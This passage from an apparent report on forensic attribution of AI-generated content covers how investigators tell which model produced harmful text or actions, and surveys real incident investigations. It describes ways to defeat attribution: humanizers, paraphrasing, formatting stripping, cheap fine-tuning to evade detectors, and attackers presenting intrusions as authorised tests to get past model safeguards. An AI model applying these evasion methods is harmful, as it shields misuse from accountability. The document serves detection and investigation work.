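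Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the official model several times, then rank the suspicious reply and the official ones by how typical they are of that model. If the service is running the official model, its reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With four official replies, it would come last one time in five, and last in four successive turns one time in 625. In tests on two commercial models, the method caught 81 per cent of substitutions after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of conversations with the official model. But it requires the full conversation and access to the official model, which may have changed or disappeared by the time an investigation begins.

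Providers sometimes substitute a model that is no cheaper than the one they advertise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) alleged that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own models' work. According to the report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days, and DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected users of coding tools. Anthropic is an interested party, but it had the forwarded requests on its own servers. If one of those answers had caused harm, both the customer's log and the provider's name would have pointed to the wrong model.

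### What relatives share can't tell them apart

Lineage tests work because a fine-tune keeps most of its parent's behavior, but this also makes its profile nearly collinear with its parent's. If a fine-tune gives its parent's answer to 39 of 40 questions, the 39 matching answers are strong evidence of the family but give almost no help in deciding which of the two models is running. Another fine-tune of the same parent may also give those answers.

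This is why the police could hardly tell which scam emails came from A and which came from its fine-tune. Lineage evidence wouldn't help, because both models would pass a test for descent from A.

To separate relatives, investigators need features that changed after the models diverged. A planted mark is the clearest example. The subject matter of the fine-tuning may also help, since a model fine-tuned on a law firm's letters should differ most from its parent when writing legal letters. Features that survive fine-tuning are good for finding the family, but a test designed to ignore small changes discards the evidence that could separate its members.

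### Distillation blurs the families

Related models share weights, but distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can make models alike even when they come from different companies and share no weights. It is a normal way for a company to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. The disputed cases involve companies that collect outputs from a competitor's model without permission.

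In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report covered seven Chinese companies and much larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
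| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they exaggerate some of the gaps. Alibaba's total averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day if spread over three full months, and DeepSeek's averages about 0.9 million. The other two companies got their material less directly. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, and Anthropic believes it used the service to collect such records.

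According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A fine-tune of one of these models could inherit weights from Alibaba and some behaviours from Claude. However, the number of exchanges a company collected doesn't measure how much they changed its models' behaviour.

One model can also have many teachers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists twelve models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that DeepSeek allegedly used to train its R1 and V3 models. Its details call for some caution, because it dates the training to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Still, its general picture of several teachers from competing providers agrees with Anthropic's account.

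If a model copied two teachers perfectly and equally, its profile would be halfway between theirs, so its share couldn't be identified, like that of the writing app that used both A and B. Real distillation is less exact, so it makes attribution harder but not impossible. Sun and colleagues' classifier could still usually tell DeepSeek-V3's answers from those of the other four chatbots.

Similar training data can also make models resemble each other without any copying. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A close resemblance between two companies' models is therefore not enough to show that one company distilled the other's.

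Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably identify it. Tian found that a DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations. The cause could be training on ChatGPT's answers or on ordinary web pages that contain conversations with ChatGPT. When Tian added a system prompt of the kind a reseller might use, every substitute identified itself as the advertised model.

### When different models make the same mistakes

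The evidence from an incident is often an error, such as a wrong dose or a false statement about a company, with little of the surrounding text. Unrelated models frequently make the same kinds of error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answer 568 forecasting questions. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, and at 0.74 to 0.75 for the other two pairs. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from earlier work, and an unexpected event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. But the correlations between the models are so high that a wrong forecast is poor evidence of which of the three produced it.

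*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, the errors of leading models may become less useful for telling them apart as the models improve.

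Suppose an adviser's log contains 20 wrong answers out of 200, and the police suspect that the adviser was model A or model B. They put the same 200 questions to both models. A repeats 18 of the 20 mistakes. If B also gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, it should repeat only about two. The log would then clearly point to A. If the two models share most of their weak points, B might repeat 16, and the evidence for A would be much weaker. Adding more questions of the same kind would help only slowly, because both models would make most of the new mistakes too.

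Text is less vulnerable to this problem because a single letter contains hundreds of small stylistic choices. Two models may both give a patient the wrong dose but word the advice differently, and a classifier can use the wording to tell them apart even though it has nothing to do with the mistake. A report that says only "the chatbot recommended ten times the normal dose" leaves out nearly all of that evidence.

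Errors can still identify a model if they are unusual enough, and Stemma depends on this. But its designers can search through 3,000 questions and discard any whose wrong answer is common among other models, while an investigator has to work with whatever mistake caused the harm. If many models make that mistake, it may be better evidence of how companies train their models than of which one the victim used.

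### Naming a family or a set

When investigators can't identify a single model from the evidence, they can name a family or a set of candidates. Suppose the police analyse a long email and assign probabilities of 48 per cent to model A, 44 to its fine-tune, 5 to B and 3 to C. They would have a 48 per cent chance of being right if they named A, and a 92 per cent chance if they named A's family. If they wanted to be at least 95 per cent sure, they could add B, which would bring the total to 97 per cent. These figures assume that the list includes every model that could have written the email.

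For shares, the police can likewise report the combined figure for A and its fine-tune, which loses nothing that they actually knew.

A family name is less useful when the family is large. In Qiu and colleagues' collection, 28 models descend from a single small Qwen model, and their makers may have no connection with one another. A regulator could use the family name to decide which base model to examine for a shared fault, but not to decide which maker to fine or to prove that Alibaba had anything to do with the version that caused harm.

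Investigators should also say whether a claim about a model's family concerns its weights or its behaviour. A lineage test can support the claim that a suspect model's weights descend from Qwen, if the model is available. If its behaviour resembles Claude's, the explanation could be distillation, similar training data, an earlier part of the conversation, or Claude itself answering under another name. Logs from the service that handled the request could show whether Claude answered. If those logs no longer exist, investigators may have to keep several models on the list of candidates.

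## Altered evidence and models missing from the list

The mixing equation can fit the evidence perfectly and still give badly wrong shares. This happens most easily when someone changes the texts before investigators see them, or when one of the models that wrote them isn't on the candidate list.

### What editing does to the shares

In the original email example, A wrote 50 per cent of the emails, B wrote 30 and C wrote 20. "Regards" ended 38 per cent of them, "Thanks" 24 and "Sincerely" 38. Suppose the criminal changes half of the "Regards" endings to "Sincerely" before sending the emails. The police then count 19 per cent "Regards", 24 "Thanks" and 57 "Sincerely". The equation for "Sincerely" becomes $0.30 + 0.40c = 0.57$, which puts C's share at 68 per cent instead of the true 20, with 14 for A and 18 for B.

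Changing even one "Regards" in ten raises C's estimated share from 20 to almost 30 per cent. The police would get a negative share for A, which would warn them, only if the criminal changed more than 70 per cent of the "Regards".

If the police knew which words the criminal changed and how often, they could make the same changes to the profiles. A's profile would become 30, 10 and 60 per cent, and with all three profiles adjusted, the equations would again give 50, 30 and 20. But the police couldn't work out the changes from the edited emails alone.

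### Which features survive rewriting

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's fingerprint survives different kinds of rewriting. They collected answers from eight models, each from a different family, to 799 prompts and used a simple classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

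| Version of the answers | All features | Words and letter sequences | Layout, length and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 80.1% | 52.4% |
| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 77.9% | 74.4% | 50.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
| Original wording, but without the first and last words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67.0% | 67.8% | 25.6% |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 55.9% | 53.9% | 23.1% |

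Stripping formatting from the text did more damage than paraphrasing, especially to the layout features. This can happen by accident, since copying an answer into a plain-text email can remove its headings and bold type. Word choice is more reliable evidence, although a thorough paraphrase weakens that too.

Commercial "humanizers" rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that three open-source detectors classified every humanized review as human, while Pangram's software still flagged 92.8 per cent of them as at least partly AI-written. These detectors only distinguish AI text from human text, so they don't identify which model wrote it.

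Humanizers can change facts as well as style. In *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), each of 11 commercial tools altered at least one name, number or quotation in 35 to 65 per cent of the documents that contained any, or 11 to 58 per cent when only names and numbers were counted. A provider that searches its logs for the exact sum in a false invoice could therefore miss the conversation that produced the invoice. Searching for several details separately would be safer.

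Human editing may be harder to deal with. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) concludes from earlier studies, including one of 6,500 texts edited by experts, that human editing harms detection more than a change of model does. However, ordinary users don't remove every trace of AI writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their own style. This moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards that style, but they were still much closer to AI text than to what the same people wrote unaided. The experiment measured resemblance to AI text, so it doesn't show how well a classifier could still tell which of several models wrote a draft.

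### How much editing is too much?

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, prove that there is an exact limit under certain assumptions. In their model, an editor replaces each token with probability $\varepsilon$ and can choose any replacement. The editor can make AI text statistically identical to human writing if

$$\varepsilon \ge 1 - e^{-D_0}$$

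For one human writer, $D_0$ is the logarithm of the largest ratio, across all tokens, of a token's probability under the AI model to its probability under the writer. With several possible writers, $D_0$ is the smallest of these values. Below the limit, a suitable test will make fewer and fewer mistakes as the text gets longer, but above it no amount of text is enough.

The same reasoning applies to two models. A uses "Regards" three times as often as B, and no other ending has a higher ratio, so the limit is $1 - 1/3$, or 67 per cent. Someone would have to replace two-thirds of A's endings, chosen at random, to make its emails look exactly like B's. For A's fine-tune, which uses "Regards" 58 per cent of the time compared with A's 60, the limit is only 3.3 per cent, so replacing one ending in 30 would remove the difference.

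Real editors rarely make the changes that would most damage detection. More often, they add a few unusual words that outweigh the evidence in the rest of the text. Li and colleagues address this with "clipping", which limits how strongly any single token can count against AI authorship. They replaced 20 per cent of each AI text with human passages and set each detector to wrongly flag 5 per cent of human texts. When the replacements were at random places, clipping raised the detection rate of the Binoculars detector by 27 percentage points.

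A single label can be misleading when a person and a model have each written part of a text. In *PaLD*, Lei, Hsu and Chen (2025) gradually replaced two human texts with AI writing. A standard detector still classified one text as human-written when AI had written up to 75 per cent of it, but classified the other as AI-written when AI had written only 25 per cent.

Lei and colleagues instead estimate the AI share. They have a model fill in randomly chosen sentences of human texts, which gives them mixed texts with known shares, and record the detector's score for each. From this they learn which scores are typical of each share. For a new text with score $T$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible share $\delta$:

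$$P(\delta \mid T) \propto P(T \mid \delta)\,P(\delta)$$

$P(\delta)$ is how likely each share seemed beforehand. The result is a range of shares, such as 21 to 45 per cent. Its accuracy depends on how closely the practice texts resemble the real one, and it doesn't identify the model.

### When the model itself changes

A source profile can also become out of date because the provider changes the model. Suppose A used to end 60 per cent of its emails with "Regards" and 30 per cent with "Sincerely", and an update changes these figures to 50 and 40. If the police still use the old profile, they will estimate A's share of the emails at 41 per cent instead of 50, and C's at 33 instead of 20, even though C's provider has done nothing.

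Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested how accurately classifiers identify a text's model family after such changes. They trained classifiers on short texts from the oldest of four versions in each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), then tested them on texts from the other three versions. Guessing the family at random would be right 20 per cent of the time.

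| What changed after training | Four existing classifiers | Ko and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.5–99.6% | 99.7% |
| Kind of text and system prompt | 94.7–95.3% | 98.0% |
| Model version | 70.2–72.0% | 84.3% |
| All of these | 63.3–65.3% | 74.3% |

One of the four was Sun and colleagues' classifier, whose score fell from 99.6 to 72.0 per cent on newer versions. Ko and colleagues' method trains a separate language model to imitate each family, then checks which of these models assigns the text the highest probability. It also limits how much evidence any one token can contribute, which helped most when the version had changed. The method was still wrong about one time in six on newer versions.

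Changing the kind of text and the system prompt reduced accuracy far less than changing the version. The test changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects, and the new system prompts only gave the model a persona. Other instructions also seem to preserve most of the fingerprint. When Sun and colleagues told four models to write in plain text without formatting, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 91.4 per cent. With a limit of 100 words, it was 93.0 per cent. Sampling settings such as temperature have even less effect.

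A change of language can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on AI-written books in one language and tested them in another. Neural classifiers kept some of their accuracy, but methods that counted words scored close to zero in most cases. Police who have tested the suspect models only in English shouldn't use word counts from those tests to attribute a scam written in German.

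Investigators therefore need profiles from around the date of the incident, in the right language. The provider may have withdrawn that version by the time they investigate, so someone would have to collect and date samples of each model's output before an incident happens.

### A model that nobody listed

Now suppose nobody has edited the emails and all the profiles are correct, but C wrote nothing. A wrote 50 per cent of the emails, B wrote 30, and a model D that the police have never heard of wrote 20. D ends its emails with "Regards" 30 per cent of the time, "Thanks" 30 and "Sincerely" 40. The collection then contains 42, 26 and 32 per cent. The police solve the equations for A, B and C:

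| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Estimated share | 56.25% | 38.75% | 5% | Not on the list |

The police attribute one email in 20 to C, which wrote none. D's endings happen to match a blend of 31.25 per cent A's, 43.75 per cent B's and 25 per cent C's, so solving the equations assigns D's emails to those three models in the same proportions.

The shares fit the collection exactly, but with three endings and three models, some set of shares will fit any collection exactly. A negative share is the only possible sign of a problem.

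Another feature can reveal D only if D differs from the blend on that feature. Suppose A opens 80 per cent of its emails with "Dear", B 40 per cent and C 50 per cent. The estimated shares then predict "Dear" in 63 per cent of the collection. If D uses it only 10 per cent of the time, the true figure is 54 per cent. With 1,000 independent emails, that gap is nearly five standard errors, so the police would know something was wrong. But if D uses "Dear" 55 per cent of the time, the same rate as the blend, the prediction is correct and the police would not detect D from this feature.

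Real classifiers make the same kind of error. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to name the company behind texts from 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. The three best models identified Anthropic, Google and OpenAI correctly at least 97 per cent of the time, but eight other companies at most 35 per cent of the time. These three models attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. At such rates, 100 texts by Claude and 100 by Kimi K3 would produce about 187 attributions to Claude, nearly half of them wrong.

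Distillation may explain those two cases, since their texts shared some of Claude's traits, such as dry wit. Most of the other open-weight texts that the models attributed to Claude had few of these traits. Desai and colleagues conclude that the models were defaulting to a company they knew. Recent models were also hard to identify exactly. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the exact model for 64 per cent of texts from three older models, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

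A criminal can also create an unlisted model cheaply by fine-tuning an existing one. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four models to write like ordinary social media users, for between 3 cents and $26 each. Detectors did much worse on these posts than on the original models' posts, especially without access to the fine-tuned model. Training a detector on closely related fine-tuned models didn't solve the problem. Human readers correctly identified posts from a fine-tuned GPT-4o only 54 per cent of the time.

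### Checks from environmental science

Scientists who trace river mud back to fields, banks and roads face both problems, because chemicals can change in the water and a source may be missing from their list. They commonly begin with a range test, which drops any chemical whose concentration in the mud lies outside the range found in the sources. They also prefer chemicals known to stay stable in transit. AI investigators could choose features in the same way, by editing texts of known origin and keeping the features that change least. Modarres and colleagues' results suggest choosing words over layout.

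A stricter check is whether the mixture, measured on all the features together, lies inside the triangle, or larger shape, that has the sources at its corners. If it lies outside, a source is missing, a profile is wrong or something has altered the evidence.

Neither check detects the errors in the email example. After the criminal's edits, every ending is still within the range of the three models' profiles, and the collection lies inside the triangle because the shares are all positive. The same is true when D is missing.

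Checking smaller batches can help reveal a missing model. Suppose D instead ends 80 per cent of its emails with "Sincerely" and 10 per cent with each of the other sign-offs, which no blend of A, B and C could match. The whole collection still gives believable shares of 51, 24 and 25 per cent. But if D wrote all of one week's emails, that week's batch would give B a share of minus 31 per cent.

The remaining safeguard is a residual category for whatever the known sources don't explain. At Welby, the estimated contributions left about 6 per cent of the measured particles unassigned, and the food-poisoning example left 40 of 720 patients without a source. The email equations leave no remainder, because the shares always add up to one. The police could add "some other model" to the list, but they don't know its profile. From the collection with the original D, they could then conclude only that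 A wrote at most 70 per cent of the emails, since a higher share would produce more than the observed 42 per cent "Regards". The limits for B and C are 52 and 46 per cent, and any of the three might have written none of the emails.

### Classifiers that can answer "none of these"

Open-set attribution lets a classifier reject an item instead of choosing a candidate, usually when its confidence falls below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the classifier rejects more items from unlisted models, but also more from listed ones.

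In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026), Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan trained a classifier on 17 image generators and tested it on 10 others, repeating this with five different selections. When tested only on known generators, it was right 95.8 per cent of the time. They then set a threshold at which the classifier accepted 95 per cent of images from known generators. It rejected 99 per cent of images from Imagen 4, but only 41 per cent from SDXL, 8 per cent from one of SDXL's fine-tunes, and 3 per cent from DALL·E 3. On average, it rejected about 53 per cent of images from unseen generators, so it attributed nearly half of them to the wrong generator.

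Results for other media are similarly mixed. The classifier in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) rejected 69 per cent of recordings from unseen speech generators. A version that separated the known generators better was more likely to accept recordings from unknown ones.

*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested text attribution on AI-written books averaging 49,000 words. With plenty of training data, the best methods had an F1 score of 0.96 on books from known models. The best score for rejecting books from an unseen model was 0.58, and it varied widely between tests. A method that counted words and phrases did very well on known models but scored only 0.28 on unseen ones. These scores are probably optimistic for scam emails, which are far shorter than books.

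Greco and colleagues found that one neural classifier became worse at rejecting unseen models in English, Italian and Chinese when trained on more books. They suggest that it became overconfident.

Ko and colleagues tested a version of their method that could attribute a text only to GPT, Claude or Gemini, or reject it if none of the three explained it better than an ordinary language model did. Among unlisted models, it rejected 68 per cent of texts from Falcon3 and 75 per cent from Granite, but at most 0.4 per cent from seven recent Chinese models. It attributed 85 per cent of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 could name any company, and it correctly named Kimi's developer, Moonshot, for 77 per cent of K2.6's texts. The two studies used different texts and methods, but leaving Moonshot off the list probably explains much of the gap in results.

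The number of rejected items isn't enough to estimate how much material came from unlisted models. Suppose Livne and colleagues' classifier rejects 14.4 per cent of a large collection of images. It would reject 5 per cent even if every image came from a listed generator. If the unlisted generator is as easy to reject as Imagen 4, it made about 10 per cent of the images. If it resembles an SDXL fine-tune that the classifier rejects only 26 per cent of the time, it made about 45 per cent. The usual correction for a classifier's mistakes requires the rejection rate for the unlisted generator, which nobody can measure without knowing which generator that is.

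Another approach is to check one candidate model at a time. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Anubis, a tool that takes a set of code samples and a single model and tests whether most of the samples came from that model. Anubis works without a complete list of candidates, but it requires the probability that the model assigns to each sample.

Investigators can also look for groups among the unexplained items. Livne and colleagues grouped images from ten unseen generators by similarity, without specifying the number of generators. This produced five to nine groups, most of them dominated by one generator. When generators were merged, they were mostly from the same family. If investigators later suspect another model and have sample images from it, they can add it to the classifier in less than two minutes, then check whether it produced one of the unexplained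 groups.

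## What investigators of real incidents have relied on

Investigators who have named the model behind a real incident have usually found its name in a record, such as a provider's log, a transcript on a hacker's server or instructions written for the model. None of the published accounts of the cases below relies on a watermark, a lineage test or a trained classifier to name a model. Which models get named therefore depends heavily on who holds the records and who is willing to publish their contents.

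### Logs inside the provider

The most certain identifications come from providers' own logs. In its September 2026 report on misuse, which also contains the accusations about distillation, Anthropic describes hackers, propagandists and fraudsters whose operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Because they had sent their requests to Claude, the company could examine the requests on its own servers and tell which models had answered. The misuse cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, while the more powerful Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one distillation case.

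A log like this identifies the model without a candidate list or a source profile, and editing the output doesn't change it. But outsiders can't inspect the log, so they have to trust the company. Anthropic does publish network addresses and domain names that other investigators can look for. These help identify the hackers' equipment, but they don't confirm that Claude was involved.

Anthropic's logs already show which model answered, so attribution means something different inside the company. Its *Threat Intelligence*, which outlines how its investigators work, uses "attribute" to mean working out who was behind the activity.

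A provider sees only its own model's part in an attack. One French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and had agents vet findings from different AI models. Anthropic could reconstruct Claude's work from its logs, but it can't tell from them what share of the whole attack Claude carried out, because the other models' records would be elsewhere.

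### Files on the attacker's server

Investigators outside the AI companies depend on the evidence they can get from hackers' activity, and a victim's computer may contain very little. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America that the security company Kaspersky investigated. The language model ran on the attackers' control server, where it planned each step. The program on the victim's machine had no AI in it and only carried out the commands it received. Someone examining that machine might recover the commands, but the prompts and the model's name would be on the server.

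Investigators can sometimes see files on the attackers' server. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that an espionage group with links to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used ARTEX, a ready-made framework for running AI agents, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains that the server controlling the agents exposed its files from time to time, and that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work.

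CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM". According to Zorz, ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, and CrowdStrike couldn't identify the second model.

The evidence for DeepSeek is probably good, since transcripts are close to what a provider's log would contain. But it comes from one company, and Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage it drew on cites confirmation from a government or a victim. Identifying DeepSeek also doesn't establish where the model ran. Its models are open-weight, so the agents could have used DeepSeek's own service, a hosting company's copy or a private one, and a regulator would have to look for more records in a different place in each case.

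None of these investigations estimates a model's share more precisely than "mostly", and it isn't clear what that share measures. ARTEX divides the work among a main agent, planners and workers. In one intrusion, the planners alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens. Suppose the planners ran on DeepSeek and used 90 per cent of all the tokens, while the workers ran on the other model and issued 90 per cent of the commands. DeepSeek's share would then be 90 per cent if measured by tokens and 10 per cent if measured by commands.

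Investigators have also identified DeepSeek from instructions that an attacker wrote for it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the attacker's customised copy of Hermes Agent, an open-source framework. One file contained instructions for DeepSeek, by name, to use the attacker's own search script, and an add-on used DeepSeek to turn ordinary language into search queries. Unit 42 concluded that DeepSeek had done the reasoning while Hermes gave it tools and passed on its commands.

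Instructions like these show which model the hacker meant to use. By themselves, they are weaker evidence of which model carried out a particular step, because a hacker can connect a different model and leave the old instructions in place. A transcript that records the model at each step would settle that question.

### Taiwan: 1,395 files and no model

In early July 2026, hackers spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems with up to eight AI agents at a time. They took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream learned of the attack from a 160-megabyte archive of 1,395 files that it found online, according to an August 2026 article by Tom's Hardware.

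Dream used those files to identify the two frameworks behind the agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and to reconstruct which systems the agents had mapped. TechRadar reports that the archive's documentation contained Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while data from the targets was in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Dream didn't tie the attack to a known group and described the victim only as a government in the Asia-Pacific. Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against Taiwanese government agencies, as Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports.

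But *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dream could not determine which model the agents had used, and that the ministry didn't name one. So investigators can know the harness, the victim and the operators' language and still not know the model.

CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* states that the hackers used open-source AI models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are frameworks. An open-source framework can send requests to a closed commercial model, so knowing the framework doesn't reveal whether the model was open. Anyone who copied that description of the models into an incident database would record something Dream hadn't established.

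One weak clue in the archive was that the hackers had presented the attack as an authorised security test to get past the model's safeguards. This suggests that the model refused some requests, or at least that the hackers expected it to, which makes a model with its refusals removed a little less likely. Many closed and open-weight models would still fit.

### Google's findings: types of model, but no names

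Google reported in November 2026 that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system it calls exploit_agent to run attacks with no human directing any stage. Google's researchers found that the system combined frontier models (the most capable ones) with models the hackers hosted themselves. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, does not name any of the models.

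The evidence about people was stronger than the evidence about models. The code had comments in Russian, and victims' data on one of the hackers' servers pointed to French websites. Google still did not name a group or state. Comments are easy to fake, and a model can write them in any language on request.

One settings file included instructions on where to enter API keys, the codes that identify a customer's program to a provider. A recovered key could be useful because the provider that issued it can look up the account and its requests. No provider could look up requests to the models that the hackers ran themselves.

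### Propaganda and abusive images

Published text gives outsiders more evidence than a break-in does, but in its influence cases Anthropic still identified the model from user accounts on its own service. One account belonged to an operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operation ran about 70 fake news websites, with matching accounts on X, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

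Someone had registered the domains of the seemingly independent sites from France within ten weeks and hosted them together. A single operator account connected the sites. The operation's prompts all specified the same output format, including three or four internal links per article.

A reader of one site would have had only the articles as evidence, many of them slanted rewrites of real journalists' stories. Such text is probably as hard to attribute as the revised abstracts in Geng and colleagues' study.

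Anthropic has firm evidence that the operation used Claude, but this doesn't prove that Claude wrote all 8,913 articles. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share by comparing the published articles with the answers in its logs. An article without a match might have come from another model or a person, or Anthropic might already have deleted the relevant log.

Another operation produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Its operator pushed Claude to drop the formatting habits that make text look AI-generated. This would have weakened a classifier that relied on layout, but it couldn't affect Anthropic's logs. But Anthropic began its review only after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence. These groups had reporting on the network, and Anthropic had logs of what the network asked Claude to write.

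Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens in an influence operation after the material is published. It depends on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting to find out where the text went. Anthropic can therefore use its logs to connect Claude to a draft, but it needs outside evidence to show that an audience read or heard that draft.

A case of abusive images also depended on a provider's access to its own service. In a December 2024 lawsuit, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer keys to make harmful images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft later said the group's output included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The company could examine how the stolen keys had been used on Azure, and a court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Someone who found one of the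 images on a forum would have had access to neither source of evidence.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Provider's logs | Exposed or seized infrastructure | Leftover prompts or keys | How firmly the model was named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, July 2026 | None reported | Online archive of 1,395 files | Text presenting the attack as an authorised test | Not named |
| Vapor Panda | None reported | Control server that exposed its files | Agents' transcripts | DeepSeek, fairly firmly; second model not named |
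| Unit 42's case | None reported | The attacker's customised software | Instructions addressed to DeepSeek | DeepSeek, fairly firmly |
| Google's exploit_agent | None reported | Server with victims' data | Settings file for API keys | Only by type |
| Anthropic's hacking cases | Yes | Attackers' network addresses and domains | Stolen keys in several cases | Claude, firmly |
| LKM's fake news sites | Yes | Shared hosting for about 70 sites | Prompts with a fixed format | Claude, firmly |
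| Azure image abuse | Yes | Seized website | Stolen keys | DALL·E, firmly |

Output style doesn't have a column because it didn't identify the model in any of these cases. The closest thing to a judgement from style came after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) appeared. Most didn't work, and Otto reports that they were probably AI-generated, but that judgement doesn't identify a particular model.

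A statistical fingerprint would have added little in the three cases with provider logs. It would be more useful for identifying the model in the Taiwan attack and Vapor Panda's second model.

Vapor Panda looks like the better test, provided the transcripts show which model wrote which passages. Bot Mutiny repeats a description of ARTEX as open-source, so researchers could run candidate models in the same framework on harmless practice systems. Using the same framework matters because Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier did little better than chance when the harness changed. Researchers could check the classifier on the passages known to be DeepSeek's, and if it misidentified those, there would be no good reason to trust its answer about the others.

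The agents' shared record could still mislead it. They stored what they had learned there, so each model may have read and imitated the other's text, much as the cheaper models did in Tian's long conversations. The second model might also be missing from the list. But even an uncertain match could help CrowdStrike decide which provider to ask first to search its logs, which would be much safer than a public accusation.

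### Stolen keys and forged names

A log can identify the right model but the wrong person if an attacker uses someone else's API key. The activist who attacked European parties worked for a month using only stolen keys, with software that switched between them and mixed its requests with those of the real owners. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

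Anthropic lists "cover" among the advantages of a stolen key, because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. An investigator who obtained only the account name could question a company that was itself a victim. Request times, network addresses and prompt content can help separate the thief's requests from the owner's.

Customers can also be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed the requests to a different model. The group also stole its customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. Somebody else's attack might then appear in Anthropic's logs under a customer's account.

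Names in a website's visitor log are even easier to forge. AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers, and a crawler normally sends its name in a line of text called the user agent. OpenAI's crawler uses the name GPTBot, but anyone can put that name in their own program. A hacker scanning for weak websites can do this to pass as an AI company's crawler, especially if the website lets known crawlers through.

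The website's owner can check the visitor's network address against the list OpenAI publishes for its crawler. If the address isn't on the list, the name the visitor gave is probably false. If it is, the visit very likely came from OpenAI's systems, but that doesn't show that a language model chose the page, or which model did.

### Which models get counted

Published cases are a poor guide to how often each model is involved in harm. Anthropic publishes what it finds in its own logs, so its reports mostly involve Claude. It also selects its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. A provider that never looked for misuse, or never published what it found, would appear to have a cleaner record.

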